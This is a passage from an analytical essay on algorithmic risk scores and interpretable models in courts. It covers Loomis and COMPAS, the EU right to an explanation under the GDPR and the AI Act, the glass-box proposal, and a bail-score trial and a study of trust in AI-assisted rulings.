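- COMPAS was developed for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Only one of these warnings concerns secrecy, and none concerns complexity. A point score that anyone could read would also be based on group data and need local validation. Warnings may also have little effect. The report on Loomis already said that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them when refusing probation.

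The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied heavily on this statement. It therefore did not have to decide what a defendant is entitled to know when a secret score does change the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. A defendant would struggle to prove that a judge had relied on the score rather than merely considered it.

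Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, described the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS as a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

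In the leading European case, a phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, named only as CK, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company claimed trade secrecy and told her little beyond the fact that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

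In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concisely and in plain language, however complex the calculation. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

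An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had called for CK to be given enough information to check the company's account, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the scores the same rule produced for six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require all of this. It said that a national court could find it enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

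A black box can meet that standard, because its owner can change the inputs and run it again. But a readable model makes it easier to find the right comparison. Under the penalised eviction model, a tenant with a defective notice, high arrears and no written repair reports has a 29% chance of winning. Lower arrears would raise that to 43% and written reports would raise it to 48%, but only both together would raise it above 50%, to 62%. An owner who tested one change at a time could truthfully tell the tenant that neither fact would have changed the predicted outcome, even though changing both would have.

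An owner who sends an inaccurate post-hoc explanation has not explained the procedure actually applied. CK could tell that something was wrong because the two assessments contradicted each other, but most people who receive a plausible false explanation would have no such clue. Someone would need access to the program itself to detect the error.

Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Under the same procedure, Northpointe would have had to show its formula to the authority or the court, even if Loomis never saw it.

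However, this right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, explains that an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, extended the rule to credit scores when a third party "draws strongly" on them in deciding about a contract. The right probably doesn't apply when a judge reads a forecast and then reasons independently, and criminal courts come under a separate directive. Under *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge may not rely on an influential score, whereas in the EU, heavy reliance on a score gives the person a right to an explanation.

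### The AI Act and the courts

The EU's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. This category excludes purely administrative tools, such as a program that removes names from judgments. It would normally also exclude a law firm's private forecasting tool and a researcher's decision tree describing how magistrates rule.

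The EU AI Act does not require an interpretable model. The provider of a high-risk system has to document it, test its accuracy, keep automatic logs, and make it transparent enough for the court to interpret the output. The court must assign people to oversee the system who can override it and who know that people tend to trust machines too much. A black box could meet all these conditions if its provider tested it enough and wrote good instructions. Someone affected by a decision based on the output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, which the GDPR right generally does not.

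None of the high-risk requirements apply to courts yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A court could therefore keep using an unchanged system for more than three and a half years from now before having to comply. The right to an explanation was not itself postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which was, so it will probably help few people before December 2027.

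A ban in force since February 2025 prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

The technical standards that will set out what the requirements mean in practice are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development. Until the others appear, it is hard to say how much testing a provider will need to do before a court can use a model trained on 300 rulings.

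### The right to a glass box

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that American law should go further and adopt a presumption in favour of interpretable models, which they call glass boxes, in criminal cases. Brandon Garrett is a law professor at Duke University, where Rudin is a computer scientist. The government would have to justify any system that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot fully understand. If criminal courts use AI, which Garrett and Rudin do not claim they should, the two see no compelling or even credible government interest in keeping it a black box, while a defendant's constitutional rights and public safety are at stake. Garrett and Rudin (2023) had already made a similar case for forensic evidence, calling for court rulings and legislation.

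When data are scarce, the burden of proof can decide which model a court uses, because the party that carries it may have too few test cases to meet it. Suppose a county wants to use a random forest that is three percentage points more accurate than a readable tree, and that exactly one of the two models is right in 11% of cases, as in the earlier comparison on eviction rulings. A lead of that size becomes statistically significant only with about 470 test cases. With 300, the county could not prove that the forest is better, even if it is. If defendants carried the burden instead, they could not prove that the tree is just as good.

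The choice of presumption therefore depends partly on how much accuracy a readable model gives up. In *Letter to White House*, Garrett and Rudin say that nothing will be lost by requiring transparency. *Interpretable Algorithmic Forensics*, a summary from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, where Garrett is faculty director, goes further, describing black-box AI as worse in settings like the criminal system. The studies of reoffending support the claim that readable models are as accurate as conventional black boxes, but not the claim that black boxes are worse.

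The proposal also sets a high standard of readability. A juror could add up a point score, but many jurors could not follow a formula for log-odds, and few could take in an explainable boosting machine with 37 curves. Some models that researchers call interpretable would therefore fail to meet the standard. A court might let an expert explain the formula in plain language. The juror would then again depend on someone else's explanation, though the other side could check it exactly.

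A single presumption may not suit every kind of case. *Looking for the right paths to use XAI in the judiciary* (Porębski, 2024) argues that the standard should take account of the differences between branches of law. It compares interpretable models, black boxes with post-hoc explanations and unexplained black boxes against legal values, and asks which branches need interpretable models. There is a good case for this approach, since a sentencing court can take away someone's liberty and a small-claims court cannot. But the branch of law is only a rough guide to the stakes. Eviction and an unpaid invoice are both civil matters, but a tenant who is evicted loses a home. The size of the possible loss, how easily an appeal could reverse it, and whether the person has a lawyer might be better criteria. Existing law does not follow the stakes closely either, since CK won a right to an explanation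 over a €10 phone contract while Loomis, facing six years in prison, did not.

### Objections to requiring readable models

Human judges are also black boxes, because nobody can inspect a judge's brain and the judge's written reasons may not be what caused the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a version of this argument when it defended risk scores as an improvement on a judge's intuition. It would be inconsistent to reject a model for being opaque and then leave the same decision to a judge who is at least as opaque.

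The best reply is that a judge has to state reasons, and an appeal court can overturn the decision if those reasons are bad in law, whatever caused it. A model's output comes with no such reasons unless someone adds them. One formula can also affect every case in a state, whereas one judge's bias affects only that judge's cases. This reply supports holding the judge responsible and testing the model, but it does not establish that the model has to be readable. It also assumes that judges give proper reasons, but in Harris County many left a central part of the form blank.

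Choosing a model by its measured performance might also protect people better than choosing it for readability. Suppose a readable model wrongly rates 23 of 100 harmless defendants as dangerous, and a black box wrongly rates 20, three fewer. The readable model can make up the difference only if seeing its formula helps lawyers correct at least three more errors than they would with the black box. Nobody appears to have measured this in court, and the apartment experiments are only a rough guide.

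Average accuracy is also not enough for the 20 people whom the black box gets wrong, because an error rate does not help any of them show that their own score is mistaken. A court can reasonably demand both tests to decide whether to adopt a model and enough access to it for each person to challenge their result.

Another objection is that a clear score can make a bad rule look authoritative. The eviction point score deducts a point for high arrears even when the notice is defective, although arrears may then be legally irrelevant. If a court printed the score on an official form, judges might start to treat the deduction as law. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged a similar problem with COMPAS, which gives a medium or high violence score to someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early, and has a history of failing under supervision, even if that person has never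 committed a violent offence. Publishing the formula would make this pattern easier to attack, but would not stop anyone from using the score.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Eaglin criticises the debate about algorithms in American criminal law more broadly, warning against too narrow a focus on reforming particular technologies. A readable bail score may still reflect where the police make arrests, and it leaves the cash bail system unchanged. This is a good reason not to treat readability as sufficient, but it does not favour a black box, which would learn from the same records.

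### An open score in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment's formula is open, so a defense lawyer can calculate how an error in the record changes the score. Its scale for predicting missed hearings gives one point for a charge that was already pending, one for any previous conviction, and one for a missed hearing more than two years ago. One missed hearing within the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. Suppose the record shows two recent missed hearings, but the defendant was in another county's jail on one of those dates. The lawyer can show that correcting the record would remove two points, a calculation Loomis's lawyer could not have made with COMPAS.

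In the randomised trial in Dane County, court staff calculated this score for every case, but the judge received it only when the case number was even. Because staff assigned the numbers in order, neither the prosecutor nor the judge could choose which cases the judge would see the score for. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a promise to return.

A judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who goes on to miss a hearing or commit a crime, and demanding cash from someone who would have caused no trouble. The second is invisible, because nobody knows what that person would have done if released without cash. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the randomisation to get around this. The share of people who would cause no trouble is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the cases that nobody can observe cancel out:

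difference in error rates = difference in (share released who caused trouble − share released who did not)

Suppose the judge releases 700 out of 1,000 people without a score, and 140 of those released cause trouble while 560 don't. The bracket is then 0.14 − 0.56 = −0.42. If the judge releases 690 out of 1,000 people with a score, and 135 cause trouble while 555 don't, the bracket is 0.135 − 0.555, which is also −0.42. The two error rates are therefore equal, although neither is known.

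In the trial, the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge followed the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it (95% interval roughly 2 to 10 percentage points), so the score probably influenced some decisions. Following the recommendation every time would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's own. The judge still departed from it in many cases, which is consistent with taking responsibility for the result but does not prove that the judge had good reasons.

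The trial did not test whether an open formula makes a court more accountable. A test would need to randomise whether the defence receives the formula and the inputs, then count how many errors lawyers find and how many the judge corrects.

### Acceptance of unfavourable rulings

An explanation can also make people accept a decision without helping them check it. The University College Dublin press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine losing a court case decided with AI assistance. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

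| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The effects are large, but the headline overstates them. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, even participants who received an explanation rated their emotional trust below the midpoint of 4 and leaned slightly towards appealing. They were also imagining the ruling, and someone who has actually lost a home might react differently. The researchers attribute most of the effect to people feeling that the court respected them. That is a good reason for courts to explain their rulings, but a false explanation could create the same feeling.

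A lower intention to appeal is an improvement only if the ruling was right. In the following invented example, two explanations reduce appeals by the same amount overall:

| | Appeals per 100 wrong rulings | Appeals per 100 correct rulings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| Explanation that helps people find errors | 70 | 20 | 45% |
| Explanation that only reassures | 45 | 45 | 45% |

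People challenge ten more wrong rulings when given the helpful explanation, and 15 fewer when given the reassuring one. Researchers cannot tell these two effects apart from the reported averages. To do that, they would have to give people both correct and incorrect rulings, with both true and false explanations, and record which rulings people contest.
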